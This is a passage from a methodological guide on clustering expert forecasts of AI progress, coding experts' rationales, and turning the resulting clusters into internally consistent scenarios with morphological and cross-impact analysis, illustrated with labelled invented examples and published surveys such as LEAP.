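Latent class analysis has many unknowns to estimate. With three classes and ten questions that each have five possible answers, there are 3 × 10 × 4 = 120 answer probabilities and two class shares, or 122 numbers in all. A panel of 40 experts is too small to estimate them reliably. The comparison that found latent class analysis the best of four methods was about clustering patients in large health-record datasets.

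*Clustering methods with qualitative data* examined how the three methods perform on small samples. According to *Different Scripts, Different Casts*, a study of partner violence that relied on this work, the methods reached similar accuracy with as few as 50 cases, and hierarchical clustering gave usable results with 20. The comparison was designed for coded qualitative data, so it is only a rough guide for experts' ratings and probabilities.

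For a panel of 20 to 80 people, Ward's method is a sensible default, with k-means as a check. With 20 or 30 experts, the tree is small enough for the researcher to check whether every merge is plausible. Latent class analysis is worth trying only when the panel is close to 80 people and there are just a handful of questions, each with two or three possible answers. If the clusters differ greatly between methods, the researcher probably shouldn't trust any of them.

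Partitioning around medoids, a less common relative of k-means, deserves more use in scenario work. It centres each cluster on an actual expert instead of an average, so the scenario can begin from a set of answers that someone on the panel gave.

### Tapio's study of Finnish transport

Tapio showed the interest groups' representatives how Finland's gross domestic product, road traffic volume and carbon dioxide emissions from road traffic had changed from 1970 to 1996, and asked for their organisations' estimates of all three for 1997 to 2025. The representatives gave one set of estimates for the future they thought probable and another for the future they preferred, along with their arguments and the policies that would bring each about. The first round was a fairly open questionnaire and the second a fairly structured interview.

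In *Climate and traffic* (2002), he reports that his cluster analysis of the numbers produced six clusters. He interpreted the clusters using theoretical scenarios that differ on dematerialisation (roughly, getting the same output from fewer resources) and immaterialisation (demand moving towards things that need fewer resources).

Finnish road transport showed little dematerialisation and no immaterialisation from 1970 to 1996. Yet all six clusters expected dematerialisation by 2025, and five expected immaterialisation, so none described a continuation of past trends. The panellists may have had good reasons to expect a break, but representatives of interest groups may also have let their hopes influence their estimates. Either way, cluster analysis can't supply a future that no panellist put forward. In a study of AI, the researcher should check whether an obvious possibility, such as the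 continuation of current trends, is missing and, if so, add it and identify it as her own.

Tapio's columns contained only outcomes, like the dates in the six-expert example, so cluster analysis couldn't separate people who gave similar numbers but held different theories. That helps explain why he found such people in his interviews. He also conceded that cluster analysis can't settle how many scenarios there should be, although it gives the researcher better arguments for her choice. Later Finnish studies sometimes had too little data for a full cluster analysis. *The unholy marriage* offers advice on this and other pitfalls.

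*Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study* (Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck, 2021) describes the methods of a later Delphi study of door-to-door air travel in 2035, which used hierarchical clustering. A panel of 43 people, 38 of whom stayed for the second round, rated 17 statements about the future on seven-point scales for probability, impact and desirability. The researchers tried four clustering algorithms on the seven statements on which the panel agreed. Three of them (k-means, Ward's method and a fuzzy version of k-means) gave the same three clusters, which became three scenarios.

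The agreement between algorithms is reassuring, but they grouped statements by the panel's average scores, so the clusters show which statements are similar and don't identify camps of experts. One scenario rests on a single statement. The researchers also excluded the ten statements that divided the panel, which would be the most useful ones for identifying camps, and discussed them separately.

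Schmalz and colleagues recommend choosing the number of clusters with a program that calculates 30 indices and takes a majority vote. This saves time and makes it harder for analysts to pick a number that fits the story they prefer. But many of the indices compare the same distances within and between clusters in slightly different ways, so they don't provide 30 independent votes.

### Surveys that group people by their views on AI

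Field (2025) writes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that AI experts "cluster into two viewpoints", one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine learning conference. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, before and after reading a short text about AI.

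The clusters in this survey consist of beliefs. Field calculated the correlations between statements and drew a network linking those with a correlation of at least 0.25. The tool cluster contains three statements, including "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and the agent cluster contains two. Field doesn't report using an algorithm to sort the respondents themselves, so the survey doesn't establish that there are two groups of people.

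Its figures suggest that many respondents would fit neither group neatly. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, a tool belief, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, an agent belief. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both (43 + 77 − 100).

Field did ask about one driver of progress, by including the statement that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. Only 27% of respondents agreed. Safety researchers agreed most, averaging 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. But there were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship programme. The statement is missing from the network of strongest correlations, so people who share the tool or agent viewpoint may still disagree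 about methods.

Luye Bao and colleagues used latent profile analysis to group 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the risks and benefits of AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), summarising that study in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report that 40.9% fell into an ambivalent profile that saw high risks and high benefits, 28.8% into an ambiguous one, 20.6% into a positive one, 9.5% into a sceptical one and 0.2%, or about five people, into an indifferent one. A panel of 50 with the same mix would include about twenty ambivalent scientists, five sceptics and probably nobody from the indifferent profile, which is one more reason to recruit for the camps deliberately.

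Surveys of the public use the same methods on a larger scale. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) divides 5,255 American adults into four classes. The largest (42.8%) is the "concerned pragmatists", and another 29.1% are extremely alarmed about every risk in the survey. If the four classes exist, the model would place about 89% of people in the right one on average. But the alarmed class looks in part like a more intense version of the pragmatists, so some of the boundaries may just divide a continuous scale of worry.

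*When Will AI Transform Society?* is the closest of these surveys to the subject of timelines. It used latent class analysis to group Swedes by how they expected AI to develop, then tested whether their knowledge of AI and social background predicted their group. For an expert panel, a simple table of clusters by employer and profession would show whether background is related to cluster. None of these surveys grouped AI experts by what they think drives progress.

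### How to tell whether the clusters are real

K-means always returns the number of clusters the researcher specifies, even if the data contain none. Suppose thirty experts each give a different year, from 2030 to 2059. The dates are evenly spaced, so the panel has no camps. With k = 2, the algorithm still splits the panel between 2044 and 2045, and the two clusters account for 75% of the variation. Three clusters would account for 89%. A researcher who hadn't looked at the individual dates could easily report an early camp and a late camp.

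The silhouette score measures how well each expert fits. Let a be the expert's average distance to the other members of their own cluster, and b their average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette score is close to 1 for an expert well inside a well-separated cluster, around 0 for one on the border, and negative for one who is closer to another cluster. In the six-expert example, A's average distance on the ratings is 1.4 to B and C and 9.7 to D, E and F, so A scores (9.7 − 1.4)/9.7 = 0.85. The average over all six experts is 0.83 for the rating clusters and 0.88 for the date clusters, with the latter measured on dates. Both averages are high, so the score doesn't help choose which columns to cluster on.

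The average silhouette can also make groups look more distinct than they are. The thirty evenly spaced experts score 0.60, which many textbooks would call reasonable structure, because splitting a line of people at any point leaves most of them far from the other group. The score means little unless the researcher compares it with scores from data without clusters.

To test whether the clusters arose by chance, the analyst randomly reorders each column of answers separately, so that every expert ends up with a mixture of other people's answers. She then repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of k. She does this a thousand times. If more than about 5% of the shuffled datasets give clusters as tight as the real ones, the real clusters could well be an accident.

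Six experts are too few to pass the shuffle test, even though they split very cleanly into two groups. There are 720 ways to reorder the second column of ratings against the first, and 72 of them pair low ratings with low and high with high, or the reverse, as neatly as the real data do. Shuffled data therefore match the 96% in a tenth of cases. With ten experts split equally cleanly into two groups of five, the figure would be 0.8%.

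Shuffling can't test for camps in a single column, because it only reorders the same thirty dates. With several columns, it destroys every relationship between them, including those that have nothing to do with camps. Suppose a large panel is spread evenly along a line from "scaling suffices" to "new method needed". Two clusters would account for 75% of the variation in the real ratings but only about 38% after shuffling, so the panel would easily pass the test despite having no camps. In both cases, it is better to compare the real answers with those of simulated experts drawn from a smooth, single-peaked distribution with the same averages, spreads and correlations.

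Resampling tests whether the clusters depend on a few individuals. The researcher leaves out a random fifth of the experts, clusters the rest, and repeats this many times. For every pair of experts, she records how often they land in the same cluster when both are included. If the camps are solid, nearly all pairs land together either almost always or almost never. When many pairs land together about half the time, the boundary between clusters depends on which experts were sampled. With a panel of 30, she should also remove each expert in turn and check whether any cluster disappears, since a cluster that depends on one person isn't a camp.

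*Latent class analysis of conventional ultrasound features*, a study of breast cancer patients, shows how clustering can fail. Hierarchical clustering reached an average silhouette of 0.26 at best, and one of its clusters was unstable and contained just two patients. Another distance-based method scored only 0.14, and the researchers distrusted its clusters even though they were strongly associated with how patients responded to treatment. The same caution applies to weak clusters of experts that happen to match a familiar division, such as that between company researchers and academics.

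With a panel of 40 AI experts, the clustering might fail because the average silhouette is only 0.2, simulated data match or beat that score in 30 of 100 runs, and a third of all pairs of experts are newly grouped together or separated whenever a few experts are left out. The researcher should then report that her panel doesn't divide into groups on these questions. She can still write scenarios from individual experts' answers, chosen to cover the range, as long as she presents them as points on a spectrum and doesn't claim that each represents a group.

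## Studying the experts' reasons by content analysis

Experts in the same cluster may give similar forecasts for very different reasons. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other forecasters what share of US wealth the richest tenth of households would own in 2030. The share was 71.2% in 2023. Three of the respondents whose reasons they published gave forecasts between 70% and 71%. One argued that fierce competition between AI companies would pass most of the benefit to their users. Another thought the share changes slowly. The third expected poorer people to gain from growth too, partly because anyone can buy stock in a company like Tesla.

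Cluster analysis of the 2030 forecasts would group these three respondents together, but their reasons imply different outcomes if AI progresses rapidly. The first expected computing power to become cheap and its benefits to spread, while the second expected rapid progress to concentrate wealth by making intellectual property more valuable. Scenario writers have to specify which of these happens, and they can't tell from a forecast of 70% alone.

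The essay *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* makes a similar complaint about forecasting in general. It discusses a project that listed the cruxes of a disagreement (the questions it depends on) and measured how much of the disagreement they explained, but the essayist still couldn't use the results to improve a model of the world. To write a scenario, a researcher needs to know what the experts in a cluster think will cause what, so she has to study their rationales.

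### What the LEAP experts wrote

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has one of the largest collections of experts' reasons for their AI forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes its first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Each monthly survey has five or six questions, with a box for explaining each forecast. Over the three surveys, respondents wrote 1.7 million words, most of them from the public. The experts wrote about 460,000 words, averaging 92 per rationale.

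For each question, Murphy and colleagues compared the reasons for high and low forecasts, grouped them by theme and quoted examples. For one question, experts forecast what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Experts who leaned towards rapid progress typically pointed to steady gains from larger models, more data and more computing power. Many also expected AI to improve itself. Those who leaned towards slow progress often thought language models would need a "massive paradigm shift", or that energy and good training data would run short. They also doubted that AI would become reliable enough for complex tasks.

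These reasons involve three of the four drivers: computing power, new methods and AI doing AI research. Adoption came up more in a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Experts who predicted a large impact often said AI was spreading faster than earlier technologies. One who predicted a smaller impact replied that computers took about 25 years to change people's lives. Another argued that when AI speeds up one part of the economy, bottlenecks elsewhere become more costly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a fourth survey, on AI research and development.

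The LEAP analysis shows what experts argue about better than it shows how many of them hold each view. Murphy and colleagues mostly write that "many" or "a few" respondents gave a reason, so readers often can't tell whether 20% or 60% did. They planned to look for "schools of thought" by clustering the forecasts and then studying the rationales in each cluster, which is very close to the method described here.

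In an earlier study, published in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about deep learning, the approach behind today's language models, to find the sources of their disagreement. She collected 40 limitations of deep learning and traced the disagreement to five open scientific questions, about abstraction, generalisation, explanatory models, the emergence of planning, and intervention. An interviewer can ask what an expert means by a word like "generalisation", which a survey with a text box doesn't allow. But all five questions concern methods, so someone building scenarios would have to look elsewhere for disagreements about computing power or adoption. The interviews also predate reasoning models, and some of the experts may have changed their minds since.

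### Turning reasons into categories

To count reasons, the researcher first has to divide the text into units. The most useful unit is usually a passage that gives one reason, however long it is, because a whole rationale may contain several conflicting reasons and a sentence may contain only half of one. One person should mark where the passages begin and end before coding starts, because coders who divide the text differently can't easily compare their results.

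Next, she writes the list of categories. She can start with the four drivers and add others, such as regulation or a shortage of data, after reading about a fifth of the rationales. Each category should specify a direction. In LEAP, experts on both sides wrote about computing power, but one side expected it to keep growing and the other expected a lack of energy to limit it. If she used a single category called "computing power", she would count them all as giving the same reason.

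Each category also needs a definition, an example and a rule for borderline cases. Murphy and colleagues asked an open question about barriers to AI adoption, sorted the answers into nine barriers and used these in the next survey. They acknowledged that reasonable people might disagree with their sorting. Two of the barriers, cultural resistance and integration challenges, both include people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. If an expert writes that office staff will obstruct new software to protect their jobs, a coder could reasonably choose either one. A rule could assign passages about a firm's own staff to integration and passages about the wider public to culture.

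At least one category should cover how experts interpreted the question. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. Experts with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help, while those with low forecasts tended to set a stricter standard. The researchers left out a question on AI in schools because forecasters had understood it in opposite ways.

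Two coders then go through the passages separately, without knowing each expert's forecast or cluster. A coder who knows that an expert said 2060 may read a vague remark about chips as pessimistic. The results would then show that late forecasters are pessimistic about chips, even if the pessimism came only from the coder's reading.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two coders read the same 200 passages and decide whether each one claims that AI will speed up AI research.

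| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 45 | 15 |
| First coder: no | 15 | 125 |

They agree on 170 passages, or 85%. But they would agree on many even if they were guessing. Each coder says yes to 60 passages, or 30%. By chance alone, both would say yes 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and no 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58% of the passages. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the coders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

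κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.64.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On Richard Landis and Gary Koch's widely used 1977 scale, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, though they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Of the 75 passages that at least one coder marked, both marked only 45, which is less reassuring. With 200 passages, the margin of error is also fairly wide, from about 0.52 to 0.76. It would be worth improving this category before using it to compare clusters.

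Percentage agreement is especially misleading for rare reasons. If two coders each mark a reason in 10 of the 200 passages, but only 2 of those passages are the same, they still agree on 92% of the passages. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. A study of camps needs reliable coding of rare reasons, because a small camp may be the only one that gives them. The researcher should therefore calculate kappa for each category and not rely on an average.

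After the first attempt, the coders discuss the passages they coded differently, and the researcher rewrites the rules that caused the disagreements. The coders should test the new rules on passages they haven't coded before, because they will remember their decisions about the old ones.

### Comparing the reasons in each cluster

Once the coding is reliable, the researcher counts how many experts in each cluster give each reason. Here are invented results for a panel of 30 experts, clustered by forecast date.

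| Reason | Early cluster (15 experts) | Late cluster (15 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power will keep growing | 11 | 2 |
| Computing power will stall | 1 | 10 |
| AI will speed up AI research | 9 | 3 |
| AGI needs a new method | 5 | 6 |

The clusters disagree about computing power. If the coders had ignored direction, the first two rows would have merged into one row with 12 experts in each cluster, and the table would not have shown the main disagreement.

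The table counts experts because counting passages would give the most weight to whoever writes the most. In LEAP, 47% of the superforecasters' rationales were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. Counting experts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since someone who writes more has more chances to mention a particular reason.

Even a gap as large as the one in the third row, 60% against 20%, could be due to chance. A gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if the two clusters did not differ, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables. If the researcher compares twenty reasons and treats any result below 5% as a real difference, she should expect about one false finding even if the clusters don't differ at all.

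Coding errors usually make clusters look more alike than they are. Suppose 60% of the experts in one cluster and 20% in another give a certain reason. The coders notice it in 80% of the experts who give it, and wrongly find it in 5% of those who don't. They will then record the reason for 50% of the first cluster and 20% of the second, which shrinks the gap from 40 percentage points to 30.

A difference between the clusters' reasons is new information if she clustered the experts by date. If she clustered them by their ratings of the drivers, their reasons will probably differ in the same way, and comparing them mostly checks whether the experts' words match their ratings.

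Experts may also leave out reasons they agree with. An expert who doesn't mention energy may think there will be plenty of it, or may never have considered it. In a Delphi study, the researcher can list the reasons from the first round and ask everyone about each one in the second. LEAP did something similar by turning the open answers about barriers into a question for the whole panel.

### When the reasons don't match the clusters

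In the table, five members of the early cluster say that AGI needs a new method, while others in the cluster presumably think that more computing power will be enough. The researcher should reread the passages before concluding that the two groups disagree, because some of the five may count reasoning models as the new method.

If the disagreement is real, five people are enough to justify a second early scenario, with the same date but a different cause. If only one or two people disagree, she can describe their view as a variant of the main scenario. She shouldn't combine the two causes in one scenario unless some of the experts expect them to occur together.

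The opposite problem arises when experts in two clusters give the same reasons. In LEAP, two experts cited METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete was growing quickly. Both concluded that by about 2030 AI would be doing work that takes people weeks or months. One considered this close to AGI and leaned towards rapid progress, while the other thought it fitted the moderate scenario. They seem to have agreed about where the trend was heading but classified the result differently.

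When two clusters give the same reasons, the researcher should check their definitions first and then their conditional forecasts. For example, both clusters may expect AI to speed up AI research, but one may expect it to double the pace and the other to raise it by 10%. If that is the only difference, the two clusters describe the same scenario at different speeds.

The stated reasons may also have had little influence on the forecasts. The expert who leaned towards rapid progress called a median date of 2030 for AGI "mostly an intuitive guess" before explaining it. Coding can show which arguments experts find worth writing down, but not which of them influenced the forecast. Conditional forecasts test that better.

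### Coding with language models

Reading LEAP's 1.7 million words would take about 113 hours at 250 words a minute. Karger and colleagues used language models for much of the analysis. For four economic outcomes, including growth, one model extracted the drivers respondents named, and the researchers checked the list against the rationales and corrected it. A second model tagged each place where a driver appeared, and the researchers compared how often different groups of respondents mentioned it. Economists explaining why powerful AI might raise growth only modestly most often cited slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and the personal computer.

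For the rationales about policy proposals, Karger and colleagues reversed the order. People read some of the rationales and identified the likely drivers. Models then extended the list, estimated how often each driver came up and found good examples. This order seems better for a study of camps. A person checking a model's list will easily notice a wrong entry but may not notice a missing one, and the second model can only tag what is on the list.

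A language model can recode all the experts' reasons within minutes and without fatigue when the rules change, so the researcher can revise her categories several times. But two models may assign almost identical codes because they make the same mistakes. A high kappa between them is weak evidence that either is right, so she still needs to compare the model's codes with those of human coders.

Machine coding can also create false differences between clusters. Suppose half the experts in each of two clusters give a certain reason. Those in the first cluster use phrases that are common in debates about AI, and the model detects the reason in 90% of them. Those in the second use less common wording, and the model detects it in only 60%. The results will show the reason in 45% of the first cluster and 30% of the second, even though it is equally common in both. To detect this error, people should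 code a random sample from each cluster, including passages the model left untagged.

A model may also tag an answer with a reason the expert didn't give. For example, it might tag a prediction of exponential progress as a claim that AI will do AI research, because the two ideas often appear together. The researcher can require the model to quote the exact words that justify each tag. A text search will then catch invented quotations, and a person can check whether the real ones support their tags.

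Summarizing the experts' reasons can also distort them, whether a person or a model does it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that a blog post about LEAP's fifth survey left out nuance from the full report, and that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views. Good Judgment maintains a list of superforecasters and promotes their work, so it has an interest in how others describe them. Scenario writers should still work from the coded passages rather than a summary of them.

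Most Delphi studies are far smaller than LEAP. Forty experts who each write 92 words per question on ten questions produce about 37,000 words, which takes two and a half hours to read. With so little text, people should do the main coding, and a model can be an extra coder that looks for passages they missed.

### Keeping numbers and text in balance

Even after careful coding, the reasons may have little influence on the scenarios. In most of the Finnish studies that *The unholy marriage* reviews, either the numbers or the text dominated, but the other still contributed useful points. The reviewers had worked on the studies or advised them, so they knew the difficulties firsthand but were also judging their own work.

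A researcher who finishes the clusters first can easily end up quoting only the rationales that fit them. If she starts from vivid interviews, she may choose numbers to suit the stories. One protection is to draft an account of each cluster's reasons before looking at its average forecasts, then check whether the two are consistent.

The review also recommends paying attention to the panellists' style, and the rationales that Karger and colleagues published show how much this can vary. One economist's explanation of a wealth forecast consists mostly of the forecast figures. Another economist wrote several hundred words and ended by questioning the numbers. This economist had forecast that the richest tenth would own 88% of wealth in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, but wrote that allowing for a political backlash would lower the figure to about 85%. A cluster analysis would use the 88%, while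 a scenario based on the text would include the backlash. The researcher should ask the economist which forecast to use before doing either.

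## Turning groups into internally consistent scenarios

To turn a finished cluster into a scenario, the researcher must choose one condition for each dimension. She can use the cluster's most common answer on each dimension, or the average if the answers are numbers. Or she can use all the answers of the cluster's most central member, the expert whose answers differ least from the others'.

Suppose she has asked about the world of 2040 on three dimensions.

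| Dimension | Conditions |
|---|---|
| How AGI arrives | By scaling (today's methods, in a training run at least 100 times the size of today's largest); through a new method; not by 2040 |
| Largest training run | At least 100 times today's; 10 to 100 times; less than 10 times |
| Effect of AI on the pace of AI research | Little effect; doubles it; multiplies it by ten |

One of her clusters has these five members.

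| Expert | How AGI arrives | Largest training run | Pace of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | New method | At least 100 times | Times ten |
| Q | New method | At least 100 times | Times ten |
| R | New method | 10 to 100 times | Doubles |
| S | Scaling | At least 100 times | Doubles |
| T | Not by 2040 | At least 100 times | Doubles |

The most common answers are a new method, a training run at least 100 times the size of today's, and a doubling of the pace. None of the five experts in the cluster expects all three. The combination may still be a good scenario, but the writer would have to invent the reasoning that connects its parts.

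P and Q, who gave identical answers, are the most central. P differs from the other four experts on six answers in total, compared with seven for S or T and eight for R. A scenario based on P describes a future that somebody expects, and P's rationale explains how its parts fit together. But three of the five experts reject P's tenfold speed-up.

I think the central member's forecast is the better starting point, as long as the researcher then shows the draft to the whole cluster and asks what they would change. If most of them replace "times ten" with "doubles" and can explain why, she ends up with the most common combination and has reasons for it. In a Delphi study, she should also leave out any details from the central member's rationale that would identify that person.

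### Removing combinations that can't hold together

Morphological analysis, which the Caltech professor Fritz Zwicky developed, starts with every combination of one condition from each dimension. Three dimensions with three conditions each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The researcher then checks each pair of conditions and removes every combination containing a pair that couldn't hold in the same future.

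In the example, "scaling" means a training run at least 100 times the size of today's largest, so it contradicts both "10 to 100 times" and "less than 10 times". Each contradictory pair appears in three combinations, one for each possible pace of AI research. No combination contains both pairs, because the largest training run has only one size. Excluding the contradictory combinations leaves 27 − 3 − 3 = 21.

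When two excluded pairs can occur together, any combination that contains both is subtracted only once. Suppose she instead excluded "times ten" with "not by 2040", and "times ten" with "less than 10 times". One combination contains both pairs, so she would remove five rather than six and keep 22.

Checking pairs saves no work here, since there are 27 pairs as well as 27 combinations. With fourteen dimensions of three conditions each, there are 819 pairs and about 4.8 million combinations. (The model that Kilian and colleagues built from their 2022 survey has about 15 million.)

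A pairwise check can miss conflicts among three conditions. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might have enough for any two of larger training runs, more experiments and more users, but not for all three. The check also can't detect the problem with the most common answers in the cluster above, because for each pair of those answers, at least one expert gave both. The researcher should therefore read each combination in full before using it.

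### Contradictions and disputed judgements

Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives three reasons for excluding a pair of conditions: they contradict each other logically, they are highly improbable in practice, or the analyst rules them out on normative grounds. He says the analyst must clearly label normative exclusions. He reports that checking pairs this way can shrink a typical field by 90% or even 99%. Few sets of dimensions are likely to contain that many logical contradictions, so much of the reduction probably comes from judgements about what is improbable.

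Those judgements are risky when the panel is divided into camps. Experts who believe in scaling might say that a new method is very unlikely to arrive if training runs grow less than tenfold, because finding one takes large experiments. Excluding that pair would reduce the 21 combinations to 18, but it would also remove a future that expert B from the first section considers quite likely, in which laboratories look for new methods because they are short of computing power.

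The researcher should therefore apply logical exclusions to everyone, but practical ones only when every cluster accepts them. If only some clusters reject a pair as impractical, she should keep it and record who rejects it and why. The list of disputed pairs may be among the most useful results of the study, because each pair shows a specific disagreement about how AI progress works.

### Scoring how conditions affect each other

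Two conditions can be compatible but unlikely to last together. Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and a colleague introduced in 1968, asks experts how each development would affect the others. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a simpler version developed in 2001. Experts score how strongly each condition promotes or hinders each condition in the other dimensions, usually from −3 to +3. For each condition, the analyst adds up the scores it receives from the scenario's conditions in the other dimensions. A scenario is consistent if, in every dimension, no alternative has a higher total than the condition in the scenario.

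Here is a small example with invented scores. Each row shows the effect of one condition on the conditions in the columns.

| | Computing power grows | Computing power stalls | AI speeds up AI research a lot | AI speeds up AI research a little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow adoption | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing power grows | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Computing power stalls | – | – | −2 | +2 |
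| AI speeds up AI research a lot | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| AI speeds up AI research a little | −1 | +1 | – | – |

Fast adoption promotes growth in computing power because it brings in revenue. For simplicity, the example includes no influences on adoption, so either speed is acceptable.

One scenario combines slow adoption, growing computing power and AI that speeds up research a lot. Growing computing power scores −2 from slow adoption and +1 from much faster research, for a total of −1. Stalled computing power scores +2 and −1 from the same two conditions, for a total of +1. The scenario is inconsistent because stalled computing power scores higher than growing computing power, even though no two of the scenario's conditions exclude each other. Only two of the eight possible combinations are consistent. One has fast adoption, growing computing power and much faster research, and the other has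 slow adoption, stalled computing power and slightly faster research.

The result depends on the scores. Another group of experts might think that investors will pay for computing power even if adoption is slow, and change the −2 and +2 in the "slow adoption" row to 0. The scenario that failed would then pass, making three consistent scenarios.

Averaging the two groups' scores could hide this. If 20 experts give a score of −2 and 10 give 0, the average effect of slow adoption on growing computing power is −1.33. Growing computing power then scores −0.33 and stalling scores +0.33, which eliminates the third scenario. Each group should therefore fill in its own table.

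Weimer-Jehle's example has five acquaintances, each of whom can agree with a statement, disagree with it or be indifferent. Only 2 of the 243 combinations are consistent: one where everybody is indifferent, and one where two people agree and three disagree. Two of the acquaintances, Tom and Ray, share an opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. Indirect effects like this are hard to spot by reading a scenario with more than a few dimensions.

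The analyst can also start from an inconsistent scenario, switch every dimension to its best-supported condition, and repeat until nothing changes. One scenario in Weimer-Jehle's example takes five such steps to become consistent. The order of the steps is not a reliable timeline, because it partly reflects the rule that all dimensions change at once (Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld, 2026, *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*).

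Ross and colleagues also point out that the scores are rankings, but the method adds them up as if they were measurements. An expert who scores one effect +1 and another +2 may mean only that the second is stronger, not that it is twice as strong. Doubling every score doesn't change which scenarios are consistent, but raising only the high scores might. The consistent scenarios therefore reflect one panel's judgement and aren't estimates of how the world behaves. It makes sense to record how confident the experts are in each score and rerun the analysis with altered scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes a version of this test.

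Scoring also takes a lot of work. For four dimensions with three conditions each, experts have to give 108 scores, twice the number of pairs in a morphological check, because they score each pair in both directions. For most panels, I would start with the pairwise check and score only the dimensions that the clusters dispute.

### Diagrams of hypotheses

Clarke and colleagues' *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) uses a diagram instead of a table. It expands Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier map of the main disagreements about AI risk. The new map covers possible routes to advanced AI, whether AI will improve itself, what safety research could achieve, and how things might go wrong. An arrow from one hypothesis to another means that learning about the first should change the probability of the second. Some arrows represent causes and others only evidence.

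A diagram like this can show a long chain of reasoning, and the first software version accepts probabilities, which cross-impact balances don't produce. But the arrows can't form a loop, so the diagram can't directly show computing power speeding up AI research while faster research attracts more computing power. To show that loop, a modeller would have to split each driver into separate boxes for different years.

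According to *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the group planned to question experts mainly to understand their debates, not to find a "correct" answer to questions that rest on disputed assumptions. That is a sensible aim when experts disagree about which arrows belong in the diagram. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that people often contest both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the numbers in them. Expert A would draw an arrow from computing power straight to AGI, while Expert B would draw one from a shortage of computing power to the search for new methods. Giving both experts the same diagram and asking only for their numbers would miss this disagreement.

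### Why a cluster's size isn't a probability

A cluster's share of the experts isn't the probability of its scenario. If 20 of 30 experts belong to the scaling cluster, its share is 67%, but inviting ten more sceptics would have reduced it to 50% without changing anything about AI. Surveying every expert in the world wouldn't make the share a probability, because they might all consider the same future the most likely and still give it only a 40% chance.

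After writing the scenarios, she should ask each expert for the probability of every scenario, including those from other clusters. The list needs an "anything else" option, and each expert's answers must add up to 100%. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| | Scaling scenario | New-method scenario | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling cluster (20 experts) | 50% | 20% | 30% |
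| New-method cluster (10 experts) | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Average of all 30 experts | 38% | 28% | 33% |
| Average with equal weight for each cluster | 32.5% | 32.5% | 35% |

The average for the scaling scenario is far below 67%, and the averages still depend on who took part. If each cluster gets equal weight, the two scenarios are equally likely. The first two rows are the most informative because they show how likely the experts in each cluster think their own scenario is, and how likely they think the other cluster's is.

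Experts can only divide 100% probability between scenarios that don't overlap, and a detailed story about 2040 is extremely unlikely to come true exactly as written. The researcher should therefore assign each of the 21 combinations to one scenario or to "anything else", and ask experts how likely each of these groups is. Each scenario's story then illustrates its group.

### What the scenarios leave out

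A panel that gives "anything else" a probability of 33% thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the outcome will fall outside the scenarios. The Swedish Morphological Society's *List of Terms pertaining to Morphological Analysis* uses "field coverage" for a related idea, how much of the full set of combinations the chosen combinations represent. As a simple minimum, every condition that survives the consistency check should appear in at least one scenario, so a dimension with three surviving conditions requires at least three scenarios.

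The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) shows how quickly the number of possible scenarios can shrink. For the original version, written in 2023, officials chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed those that seemed incoherent or implausible, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the project. The 2026 update has six uncertainties and five rewritten scenarios. It doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, which may overlap.

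The update generally assumes that more capable AI will spread further. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, for example because of legal or organisational barriers. Many economic sceptics expect this combination, so a panel that included them would probably have produced a scenario for it. The scenarios also omit a complete halt in progress, because even the lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

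### LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid futures

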